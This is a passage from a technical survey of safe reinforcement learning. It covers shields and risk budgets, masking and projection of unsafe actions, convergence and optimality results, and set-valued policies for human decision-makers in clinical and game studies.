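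The larger MDP is also harder to learn. Each state now has a continuous range of budgets, and each choice includes a budget for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that training may converge more slowly as a result. Their method also requires the transition probabilities, though only for the parts of the environment that affect safety. In their version of Pac-Man, for example, they calculate β from the positions and movements of the agent and the ghost, without the coins. That still leaves more than 100,000 states.

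### Requirements about probabilities

Some requirements cover the agent's chances of staying safe in the future as well as what actually happens to it. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extend the budget method to requirements that contain other requirements. In their tests, the agent had to have at least a 0.9 probability of staying in states from which it had at least a 0.6 probability of never reaching an unsafe state. They suggest that a human might want to take over when the agent is outside those states.

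SC2 attaches one number to the state for each probability in the requirement. Here the inner number is the promised probability of avoiding unsafe states forever, and the outer number is the promised probability of always keeping the inner number at 0.6 or more. Because both are minimum probabilities of success rather than maximum risks, the average of each number's next values must be at least its current value.

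Suppose the outer number is 0.9, and the next step leads with probability 0.1 to a state where the inner number can be at most 0.5. The outer number in that state is 0, because the agent has already failed the inner test. To keep the average at 0.9, the outer number must be 1 in all the other next states. The 0.1 chance of failure uses up the agent's whole allowance for failing, so from those other states it must plan never to enter a state where it would fail the inner test.

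With a single budget, the minimal risk from each state determines which budgets the agent can keep to. When the requirement involves several numbers, raising one may require lowering another, so SC2 needs the set of combinations that some policy can achieve from each state. The proofs show that the final policy meets the requirement and earns as much as any policy that does, and that the agent also meets the requirement throughout training. This holds even when the agent explores by choosing at random among permitted choices, because the mixture satisfies any guarantee that all of those choices satisfy.

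### When a learned estimate replaces the model

The guarantees so far require known transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not require them, but its guarantee is weaker. PROSH sets a budget for expected discounted cost and uses a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action.

For each action it might take, the agent proposes a probability and a budget. PROSH then adjusts the proposal in three steps:

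1. It raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action, because the agent probably couldn't keep to it.
2. If the average budget is now too high, it mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the current budget.
3. If the current budget is too low even for that action, the agent takes it anyway.

Let Δ be the critic's largest error for any state and action, and let γ be the discount factor for costs. If the initial budget is x₀ and the critic's estimates show that the agent can keep to it, the expected cost is at most

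x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200Δ. If the budget is 10, an error of 0.05 doubles the cost that the theorem allows. This guarantee is therefore much weaker than a proof for known dynamics, especially early in training, when the critic has little data. The user can't calculate Δ, because that would require the true costs that the critic estimates. A large error in even one rarely visited state weakens the bound for every run.

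Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point to conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero. It does so, for example, when the learner stores a separate estimate for each state and action and explores all of them often enough. They also cite results for very large neural networks whose parameters stay close to their initial values during training. These results describe long-run behavior, so they don't ensure safety in the first episodes. PROSH can start with a budget below the true limit to leave a margin for error, but the designer has to guess how large the margin should be. The researchers still recorded occasional small violations in their tests.

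PROSH also gives up some of the guarantee on reward. Without transition probabilities, it can't check the average of the budgets that an agent assigns to the next states. The agent instead chooses one budget per action, and a fixed rule divides it among the possible next states, giving more to those where the critic predicts a higher minimum cost. This rule doesn't account for where risk would bring the most reward, so the proof that PROSH approaches the best safe reward as Δ shrinks covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one possible next state and the budget doesn't need to be divided.

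## Training a learner inside a set of safe actions

A learner behind a shield can use most standard algorithms with only small changes. Let K(s) be the set of actions that the shield permits in state s. If there are finitely many actions, the learner ignores those outside K(s). If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the shield usually replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one in K(s).

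### Masking blocked actions

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent will earn if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, a shielded learner makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs only over actions a′ in K(s′). An ordinary Q-learner takes the maximum over all actions. That would be a mistake here, because the agent never tries a blocked action and so never corrects its initial estimate. Suppose the permitted actions in s′ are worth 4 and 3, and the blocked one still has an initial estimate of 10. An unrestricted maximum would use the 10, and every action that leads to s′ would look better than it is, however long training lasted.

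Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. A mask sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and divides the others by their sum:

π_K(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s) for a in K(s), summing over all b in K(s).

Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first. The other two add up to 0.5, so the masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

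The learner must also use the masked probabilities when it computes its gradient. In a typical policy, a neural network gives each action a score, and the probabilities are the exponentials of the scores, scaled to add up to 1. If the agent takes an action and does better than expected, the gradient raises that action's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability. If masking raises the second action's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the correct factor for that action is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but the unmasked probability would give 0.7. The unmasked gradient would also lower the score of the blocked action, which the agent could not take.

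*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists deep Q-learning and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, among the algorithms with masked versions.

### Projecting onto the safe set

A continuous action can't simply be crossed off a list. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study the usual solution, in which the shield replaces a proposal u with

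Φ(s, u) = the action v in K(s) that minimises ‖v − u‖².

The projection leaves a safe proposal unchanged. If a robot proposes a speed of 3 and a turn rate of 1 when the speed limit is 2, it keeps the turn rate and cuts the speed to 2.

Markgraf and colleagues assume that K(s) is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This guarantees only one nearest safe action. Designers often choose a convex set that fits inside the true safe set, which makes the projection easier to compute but blocks some safe actions.

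A shield can also work without an explicit set of safe actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a filter that plans a fixed number of steps ahead with a model of the system. The filter looks for the smallest change to the agent's proposed action that still lets the system reach a known safe region under any disturbances within stated bounds.

### What the learner converges to

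Q-learning and several other algorithms provably converge in an ordinary MDP if they explore enough and use suitable step sizes. Alshiekh and colleagues extend these proofs to shielded learners by treating the shield and the environment as one larger MDP. Each of its states combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. A pre-shield removes some actions from this MDP, and a post-shield changes what some actions do. The result in both cases is an ordinary MDP, so the existing proofs apply.

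This argument requires the shield to stay the same throughout training. If a post-shield picks replacements at random, their probabilities must stay the same too. The learner must also observe the shield's state. In the hot-water tank, the water level doesn't show how long ago the valve moved, so to a learner that observes only the level, the shield would seem to block the same action at some times and not at others. The learner doesn't need the shield's state if the environment's current state determines which actions the shield permits, as with a rule never to enter certain cells.

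A shield that improves during training doesn't meet these conditions. For example, Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield every 1,000 episodes, as they learn more about the transition probabilities. The learner faces a different MDP after each update, so the convergence proof applies only once the shield stops changing.

The learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which is the best safe policy only if the shield permits at least one optimal safe policy. When some risk is allowed, a sound table may exclude all the optimal safe policies, as in the 10-against-4 example.

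When no risk is allowed, the largest safe set excludes no safe policy, so a learner restricted to it can still do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for both finite and continuous problems. Its "perfect safety filter" is a post-shield φ that changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the winning region.

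The proof compares two ways to calculate the best achievable reward. In the shielded environment, the learner maximises

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]

over all proposals a, where V(s′) is the best total reward from the next state. Someone who knew the safe actions would instead maximise r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] over those actions alone. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. Both calculations therefore compare the same executed actions and have the same maximum. Each has a unique solution for V, so the best rewards agree in every state of the winning region. It follows that a learner within ε of the best reward in the shielded environment is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter runs after training.

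Oh and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the winning region, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment doesn't change over time. They also assume that a perfect filter exists and stays fixed, which is the hardest condition to meet. They note that the standard way to compute such a filter doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the simulated cars in their experiments have 40 or 72 observation dimensions.

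They therefore trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version relied on a network's estimate of which states were safe and allowed some violations. Another simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still come to a stop, and allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. This check guarantees safety but may block some safe actions, so the optimality theorem doesn't strictly apply.

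### Faster and slower learning

These theorems cover only the end result of learning, not its speed. A shield often speeds up learning by taking over the hardest part of the task. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a grid while an adversary patrolled it. The agent with a zero-risk shield soon learned to reach the goal, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded agent until the end of training.

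The benefit depends on how dangerous the rewarding behaviour is. In one task that Oh and colleagues tested, a car had to circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Going faster made a crash more likely, and the filter that simulated ahead made learning much faster. The filter helped less when the car had to drive to a fixed goal, because the shortest route often avoided the obstacles.

A shield can also slow learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and a strict shield may keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy.

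### Credit for a replaced action

When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide whether to credit the result to the proposed action or to the replacement. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the agent proposes opening the valve, but the shield keeps it closed. The step earns a reward of −3 for energy use. This is the reward for keeping the valve closed, but the learner also has to record something for the proposal to open it.

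Alshiekh and colleagues compare two ways to reward a blocked proposal. With punishment, the learner records a negative reward for the proposal, say −10, and so learns to avoid blocked actions without experiencing their consequences. With pass-through, it records −3, the same reward it records for the safe action that was carried out. This is accurate while the shield is on, because proposing to open the valve has the same effect as proposing to keep it closed, but it gives the learner no reason to prefer the safe proposal.

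With either option, the shield has to stay on after training. A policy trained with pass-through may propose blocked actions freely, and punishment discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop making them.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding another moving agent. At each step the robot proposed either one action or a ranking of three, and it was trained either with or without punishment for unsafe proposals that never ran. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route. The punished robots probably needed more training, because punishing actions that never run shouldn't change the long-run values of the others when each action has its own entry in a table, as here. A ranking speeds up learning because the robot can update its estimates for up to four actions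 after a single step.

Which action to credit with the reward also depends on the learning algorithm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, which suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning because they can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO need data from their own current policy, and the shield's replacement action doesn't come from that policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore have such algorithms record the action the agent proposed, together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.

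The penalty can also grow with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract α‖u − v‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, v is the executed action and α is here the weight of the penalty. In their experiments, this worked better than the alternatives they tried. In theory, the penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because an agent can propose v directly and get the same result without being penalized. But when Markgraf and colleagues used a similar penalty to train a pendulum controller, large weights made the controller perform much worse.

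### When many proposals become the same action

Projection can leave a learner without any indication of how to improve. If the speed limit is 2, proposals of 3, 5 and 10 all become 2 and have identical results. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Suppose the best speed is 1 and the learner proposes 5. Proposing 4.9 or 5.1 instead would make no difference, so the learner gets no signal to slow down.

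The projection can be part of either the environment or the policy, and aliasing causes a different problem in each case.

- **In the environment:** The learner doesn't know that anything changes its proposals. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the value of each proposal, and adjust the policy in the direction in which this value rises. An accurate critic gives 3, 5 and 10 the same value, so there is no such direction.
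- **In the policy:** The projection is the last layer of the policy network, and the critic evaluates only safe actions. It can therefore show that a speed slightly below 2 would be better. To adjust the policy, the learner multiplies this slope by the derivative of the projection. A small change in a proposal of 5 leaves the executed speed at 2, so the derivative is zero and the slope is lost.

When an action has several dimensions, only part of the gradient disappears. For example, a robot that proposes too high a speed can still learn to adjust its turn rate. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, the gradient disappears in more directions.

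Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms, the whole training process is also the same. For example, A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates states rather than actions, makes identical updates in both arrangements if it starts with the same parameters.

For algorithms with deterministic policies, it matters whether the projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is in the environment, the critic's slope vanishes completely only if the critic is accurate, and in practice its errors may leave enough slope to learn from. If the projection is in the policy, part of the gradient always vanishes when the agent proposes an unsafe action, however accurate the critic is.

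When actions are corrected in the environment, a penalty on corrections solves the problem, because a proposal of 5 then gets a lower reward than a proposal of 3. The penalty doesn't work when actions are corrected in the policy, because the zero derivative would remain. Designers instead add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training loss. This can move a proposal of 5 back to the limit of 2 but no further, and it doesn't account for corrections that the agent may need later. Markgraf and colleagues propose training an additional critic to estimate all future penalties. This critic can also move the policy inside the safe set.

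They compared the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. A2C performed the same whether the projection was in the environment or in the policy, as the theorem predicts. Without a remedy for aliasing, TD3, a deterministic algorithm, did clearly better with the projection in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where it did slightly better with the projection in the policy. Several training runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge.

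On every task, at least one of the two remedies let the policy arrangement match or beat the environment arrangement with a penalty. The additional critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where safety and performance largely go together. The distance loss worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best safe action is often at the edge of the safe set.

However, putting the projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because training then has to differentiate through the projection. Putting it in the environment is therefore a sensible default, unless the improvement is worth the extra time.

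Aliasing can also prevent a learner from getting close to the best policy in the shielded environment, which the theorem by Oh and colleagues requires. In one illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, a quadrotor's policy settled on proposing an unsafe action, and projecting that action didn't give the best safe one.

### Removing the shield after training

A policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. In the earlier example, the policy has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its first action is blocked. Suppose each action has its own score, and training raises the masked probability of the second action from 0.6 to 0.9. The updates raise the second score and lower the third by the same amount, but leave the first unchanged. Without the mask, the agent would then take the first action with a probability of about 0.38.

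*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested this in 2022 with a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all its apples first or make the other snake crash. The researchers trained four agents with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked moves with a collision risk above 0.01. The other two had shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 that also gave the learner a reward of −100 for every blocked move.

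Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The table gives the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks and cut off the other snake.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with feedback, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with feedback, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

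When the agents ran without a shield, the one that had also trained without a shield won most often, because it had learned from its crashes to avoid collisions. The agent that had trained behind a shield without feedback won least often. Feedback on blocked moves helped, but agents trained with it still won less often than the one trained without a shield. The researchers suggest that a penalty for a move that might cause a collision several steps later is harder to learn from than a penalty for the collision itself. When they trained more cautious agents, the strict shield with feedback reduced collisions considerably, but training without a shield still produced safer policies.

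This evidence comes from one game and one learning algorithm, but researchers who later worked on robots also expect agents to depend on their shields. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent may perform badly without the filter it trained with, and they assume that the filter stays on. They mention other methods that phase out the filter during training. The theorem by Oh and colleagues also applies only to the policy combined with its filter.

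Adding a shield only after training can cause problems too. It worked well in Snake, where the agent trained without a shield won 913 games with one, about as many as the others. Robots that need continuous control may do worse. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, follow a set path with a safety filter on. A policy trained without the filter followed the path poorly, while one trained with the filter and a penalty on corrections flew more smoothly and accurately.

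One cause of such problems is chattering, in which a controller keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps stopping it, so the robot moves jerkily. Another drawback, described in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that most post-shields intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action. In a dangerous situation, they may then force it to act safely but inefficiently.

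### A cost at every decision

The shield usually stays on after training, so it has to run at every decision. A zero-risk table needs only a lookup, while projection requires solving an optimisation problem. The filter that Oh and colleagues used to check whether a car could stop simulates up to 100 steps each time.

The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculates risks while the snake is on its way to the next crossing. The researchers timed 200 calculations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case. At close to 30 steps, the average was more than 10 seconds. Calculating every risk in advance instead took about six hours for a shield that looked 10 steps ahead in a similar game.

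An online shield has no guaranteed maximum calculation time, so the agent may have to decide before the result is ready. The researchers therefore recommend online shields only where the agent has a safe alternative, such as waiting.

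## Reusing a safe set when the task, the user or the available actions change

A designer can compute a shield without knowing the reward, because soundness depends only on where actions lead. A sound set-valued policy therefore stays sound when the reward changes. A constrained policy also stays safe, but it may perform poorly under the new reward. Supporters of safe sets make a similar argument for cases where the user changes or some actions become unavailable.

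### When the reward is unknown or changes

If the requirement allows no risk, the largest safe set contains every safe policy. A learner with a new reward can search the same set for the best policy without recomputing the set. A delivery firm could use one shield for a drone trained to save energy and later for one trained to save time.

If the requirement allows some risk, a sound table may leave out some safe policies, and the best policy for a new reward may be one of them. Junges and colleagues deal with this by trying several tables in turn. They assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities but has only upper and lower bounds on the cost of each action, which the robot discovers by acting. The robot must keep its risk within a limit and reach its goal at an expected cost below a target. Each round has four steps:

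1. A solver finds a sound table that excludes the policies from earlier rounds. To exclude a policy, the table has to block at least one of the actions that the policy takes.
2. The robot explores inside this table with Q-learning. It learns the costs of the actions it tries and finds the cheapest policy that the table permits.
3. The designer computes the cheapest policy in the whole MDP, ignoring safety and using the lower bounds for any costs that are still unknown. No safe policy can cost less than this.
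4. The loop stops if the cheapest safe policy so far meets the target or matches the lower bound, or if no further table exists.

In the 0.36 example, the first table might permit a or b, followed only by d. If the lowest-cost policy in that table is a followed by d, the next table must block a or d. It can block a by permitting only b, followed by c or d. Together, the two tables cover all three safe policies.

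The loop always finds the best safe policy eventually, but in the worst case it tries every safe policy one by one, so its usefulness depends on how good the early tables are. Junges and colleagues tested it on three kinds of task. In the first, a robot crosses a grid using as little fuel as possible while a janitor moves at random. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill follows a line and is more likely to drift off it at higher speeds. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not go too far without contacting its controller.

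| Task | States | Lowest safe cost | Round | Cheapest policy so far | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 88.6 | 1 | 88.6 | 84 |
| Line | 455 | 716.0 | 1 | 717.1 | 715.4 |
| Line | 455 | 716.0 | 13 | 716.5 | 715.9 |
| Explorer, small grid | 823 | 54.5 | 1 | 113.3 | 0.3 |
| Explorer, small grid | 823 | 54.5 | 3 | 57.3 | 0.3 |
| Explorer, large grid | 1,495 | 72.9 | 1 | 163.1 | 0.42 |
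| Explorer, large grid | 1,495 | 72.9 | 7 | 78.2 | 0.42 |

The first table for the janitor task already contained the best safe policy, but the loop couldn't confirm this because the lower bound stayed at 84. The explorer's first table was poor, and after seven rounds on the large grid, the cost of its best policy was still 7% higher than necessary. The lower bound didn't help there because it doesn't account for safety, and an explorer that never communicates has a very low cost.

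If the costs change later, for example because the floor has a new surface, the robot has to repeat the learning. The designer can reuse all the tables from earlier rounds because they are still sound.

More recent theoretical work, *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026), separates the two kinds of learning. It studies an agent that must discover which actions are valid. An invalid action ends the useful part of the episode, but every attempt reveals a score that is positive for valid actions and negative for invalid ones. The score is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. Each mistake rules out one more direction in which the weights could vary, so a sensible agent makes at most d mistakes. With 20 features and 10-step episodes in which each step earns at most 1, mistakes reduce the total reward by at most 200.

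Reboul and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that when the agent must also learn the rewards and transitions, this loss adds to the usual loss from learning them instead of multiplying it. Their result also includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Validity doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent that keeps what it has learned about validity need not repeat those mistakes for a new task.

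A shield can also cover a family of environments. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train controller that must adapt quickly to circuits with different slopes. The shield starts out cautious and permits more actions as it learns about the current circuit. Each episode has its own limit on the probability of a safety failure, and these limits add up. With a limit of 0.0001 per episode, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes is at most 0.1.

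### When a person makes the final choice

Milani Fard and Pineau meant their sets for people such as doctors, who would make the final choice, so every choice in a set must be nearly as good as the best one. They define the worst-case value of an action as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) min Q(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the actions a′ that the set permits in s′. A set-valued policy is ε-optimal if, in every state, even the worst permitted action has a value of at least (1 − ε)V\*(s), where V\*(s) is the best achievable value. With ε = 0.05, a user who always makes the worst permitted choice still gets 95% of the best value.

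Near-optimal choices can conflict in the same way as risky ones. Suppose a user makes two decisions. The best first action earns 20 and the best second action earns 80, for a total of 100, so with ε = 0.05 the total must be at least 95. Each decision also has an alternative that earns 3 less. A set can include either alternative, because the worst total is then 97, but not both, because the worst total would be 94. There are therefore two maximal sets, one for each alternative.

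Milani Fard and Pineau also define a conservative set, which is unique. It permits an action if the total would be high enough even if all later choices lost the full 5%. The first alternative fails this test, because 17 + 0.95 × 80 = 93. The second passes, because its 77 is more than 95% of 80. The test compares each action with fixed numbers, so whether an action passes doesn't depend on which other actions the set permits. However, the conservative set can be smaller than necessary.

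The search algorithm for finding a largest set starts with the conservative set and adds actions one at a time. It abandons a branch once the worst-case value is too low, because adding more actions can only lower that value. The running time is still exponential in the worst case.

They applied this algorithm to data from a trial with more than 4,000 patients who had depression. Each patient went through up to four treatment steps, with 19 treatments in all. The model's state was the current step and one of four ranges of symptom scores, and a plan's value was the chance of remission. For the second step, the optimal policy gave one treatment per range. With ε = 0.015 there were two per range, and with ε = 0.02 the mildest range had four: cognitive therapy, two single drugs and a drug combination. The search took 1.4 seconds for ε = 0 and 118.7 seconds for ε = 0.02. If the best plan leads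 to remission in half of all cases, ε = 0.02 guarantees remission in at least 49%.

Milani Fard and Pineau tested the idea with a web game; no doctor used these sets in a study. Players had ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as possible. After each click on a word, the game searched for related pages and moved the player to one of the top eight at random. The researchers used 200,000 recorded moves to build an MDP with 20 topics as states and 20 groups of keywords as actions. Some people played without help, while others saw highlighted words from a set with ε = 0.1. A computer player followed the optimal policy. The table shows the average number of pages with the target word.

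| Target word | Computer | People | People with hints | p-value for the hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The study used seven words but collected enough data for only four. Each human group had between 67 and 123 people. Hints clearly helped for the first three words, and people with hints also did better than the computer. For "animal", the computer model was weak and the hints made little difference. No group saw only the words from the single best action, so the benefit may come from having any hint at all rather than from having a choice.

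*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in which players had to choose from the set. In the game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a 10-by-10 grid by putting out one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored the tiles from 0 to 1, and players could choose only those that scored within a set margin of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. A margin of 1 allowed every choice, while a margin near 0 allowed only the highest-scoring tile.

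At the best margin, about 0.1, players earned 29.65% more than people with a free choice and 2.31% more than the AI alone. This is better evidence for sets than the web game because the comparison includes both extremes, a free choice and no choice. But it comes from one simple game, and Straitouri and colleagues chose the margin for its average result, with no guarantee about a player's worst choice.

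### Sets of treatments

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) later applied set-valued policies to a larger clinical dataset. It used hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the doctor chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The algorithm needs no model of how treatment changes a patient's state. It resembles Q-learning, but its update uses the worst permitted action in the next state instead of the best one.

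With a margin of 5%, half of the health states had more than one permitted action. Healthier patients had more options on average, perhaps because the choice of treatment affects their outcome less. Tang and colleagues used two methods to estimate from test records how much value was lost by choosing from these sets, and got about 3% of the best value with one and 8% with the other. Their proof that the algorithm converges covers only MDPs without cycles or negative rewards, so it doesn't apply to the sepsis model, which has a reward of −100 for each death.

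Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, study single decisions and give a different guarantee, that the set contains an optimal treatment with at least a stated probability. One of their methods calculates a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. If the intervals for three treatments are 0.6 to 0.8, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.55, it drops only the third, because 0.55 is below 0.6.

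They trained this method on 32,480 accident records to advise on whether a patient needs a massive blood transfusion. It left the decision open for 15% of test patients. Estimated survival rates under all their methods were close to those under the clinicians. For fertility treatment, they used another method on 18,538 treatment cycles with six possible hormone doses. Most patients had several doses in their set, so a doctor could pick the lowest of these to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. However, a set can contain much worse treatments as well as an optimal one, and a set of all treatments always meets the guarantee.

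None of these guarantees rules out harm. Milani Fard and Pineau, and Tang and colleagues, limit how much value a user can lose, and value is whatever the reward measures. If the reward is survival and the best plan saves 900 patients in 1,000, a 5% margin permits plans that save 855. If the reward is remission from depression, a set may include a drug with dangerous side effects. In the sepsis study, the algorithm sometimes treated very high doses of both fluids and drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest these patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. A designer who wants both safety and near-optimal value can first compute a sound table for the safety requirement, then look for near-optimal actions inside it.

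### When an action becomes unavailable

One reason Dräger and colleagues give for computing sets of actions is that parts can fail while a machine is running. If a failure removes an action from a sound table, the remaining table is still sound as long as every state has a permitted action. Any policy that complies with the smaller table also complies with the original, so it meets the same requirement, whether or not that requirement includes a risk limit.

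A deterministic policy gives no alternative if its chosen action becomes unavailable. A stochastic policy may include another action, but that action may not be safe when used alone. In the 10-against-4 example, losing the safe action leaves only the risky one, which has twice the permitted risk.

Losing an action can also leave a state in the table with no permitted actions. Suppose the table permits a drone in a narrow corridor only to fly forward, and a drone at the entrance to enter or wait. If the drone can no longer fly forward, it has no permitted action in the corridor. When no risk is acceptable, the designer deletes the corridor state and continues the deletion algorithm, which blocks entering and leaves waiting. The designer doesn't need to restart the algorithm, because losing actions can only shrink the winning region. But a drone already in the corridor has no safe action left.

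With a risk limit, a safe policy can exist even when the set of permitted actions is empty. In the 0.36 example, if d becomes unavailable, the table that permits a and b first and only d second has no action left for the second decision. But b followed by c is still safe. The table blocked c to keep a available, so the designer has to compute a new table.

Tables of safe actions can also be reused when a requirement is added. If one table is sound for the old requirement and another for the new one, the actions they share are sound for both, provided every state has at least one. For example, if one table permits left and wait in a state and the other permits wait and right, the agent can wait. If one permits only left and the other only right, they share no action, and the designer has to solve for both requirements together.

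Strategy templates extend this to goals that the agent must keep achieving. In an example by Anand and colleagues, the agent must keep returning to c or d. A policy that always goes to d fails if the route to d closes. The template requires only that the agent keep taking one route or the other, so the agent can switch to c without solving the game again. If the changes conflict with the template, the agent needs a new solution.

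They also compared their program with a leading solver on their 1,400 benchmark problems. When all the goals were known at the start, the program was at least as efficient overall and faster in more than 90% of cases. When goals arrived one at a time, its advantage grew with the number of goals, because it could reuse its earlier work. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) shows that, in games that include chance, templates also work when any probability of success above zero is enough.

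### Policies that adapt to a new limit or task

Constrained learning can also handle change by training one policy that takes the changing quantity as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for the cost limit ξ. A self-driving car could then use one limit on an empty motorway and another in a crowded city, without retraining.

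The learner collects data under only a few limits, so it has to estimate rewards and costs for the limits in between. Yao and colleagues assume that these values have the form

Q(s, a | ξ) = ψ(s, a) · z(ξ),

where ψ describes the state and action, and z describes the effect of the limit. For each limit, their algorithm uses the estimates to find action probabilities that earn high reward within the limit and stay close to the current policy. It then trains a single network to reproduce these probabilities for every limit.

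They also assume that each part of z is close to a polynomial in ξ. For N evenly spaced training limits, they derive a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as N grows, and a bound on how far the cost can exceed a new limit. In their experiments, the method was safer and earned more reward than the alternatives, especially on tasks with many state and action dimensions. Its guarantee is weaker than soundness because it allows the cost to exceed the limit somewhat, covers only average cost and depends on assumptions that a user can't easily check.

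Related methods handle changes in reward by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and energy use, and storing the expected total of each feature under each policy. When the weights change, the learner can calculate every stored policy's new value without further trials. If all the stored policies are safe, the learner can safely switch to the best one, because changing the reward doesn't affect a policy's risk. But the learner must adopt a whole policy, because picking the best action across policies in each state could combine a with c, as in the 0.36 example.

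A conditioned policy therefore covers the changes its designer trained it for. It can handle continuous states and cost limits for which computing a table would be impossible, but it gives no assurance when a doctor overrides it or a robot loses an action. The two approaches can also be combined. With the risk-budget shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a policy trained with many starting budgets can accept a new risk limit as input without losing the shield's guarantee.

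### When variety has no value

If the task, reward and available actions never change and a program makes every choice, the agent ends up using only one policy. A factory robot that repeats one movement for years gains nothing from a list of other safe movements. A shield may still protect it during training, but a smaller set that contains the best policy would work equally well. With a risk limit, requiring a sound table can reduce reward, as in the 10-against-4 example.

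More choice can also make decisions worse. In the wildfire game, people who could choose any burning tile did much worse than the AI alone. In the sepsis study, a 5% margin left only one recommended treatment in half of the states, so there was no choice to offer there.

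## Building a safe set when the environment is not fully known

A designer who doesn't know how the environment behaves has to learn it from data, and usually needs more data for a set of safe actions than for a single safe policy. For a set, the designer has to be right about every action the learner might take, rather than only the actions that one policy takes.

### Errors across a whole table

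Suppose a table permits 200 state-action pairs, and each judgement that a pair is safe has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. If a policy visits only 20 of these pairs, the probability that at least one of them was misjudged is about 0.18.

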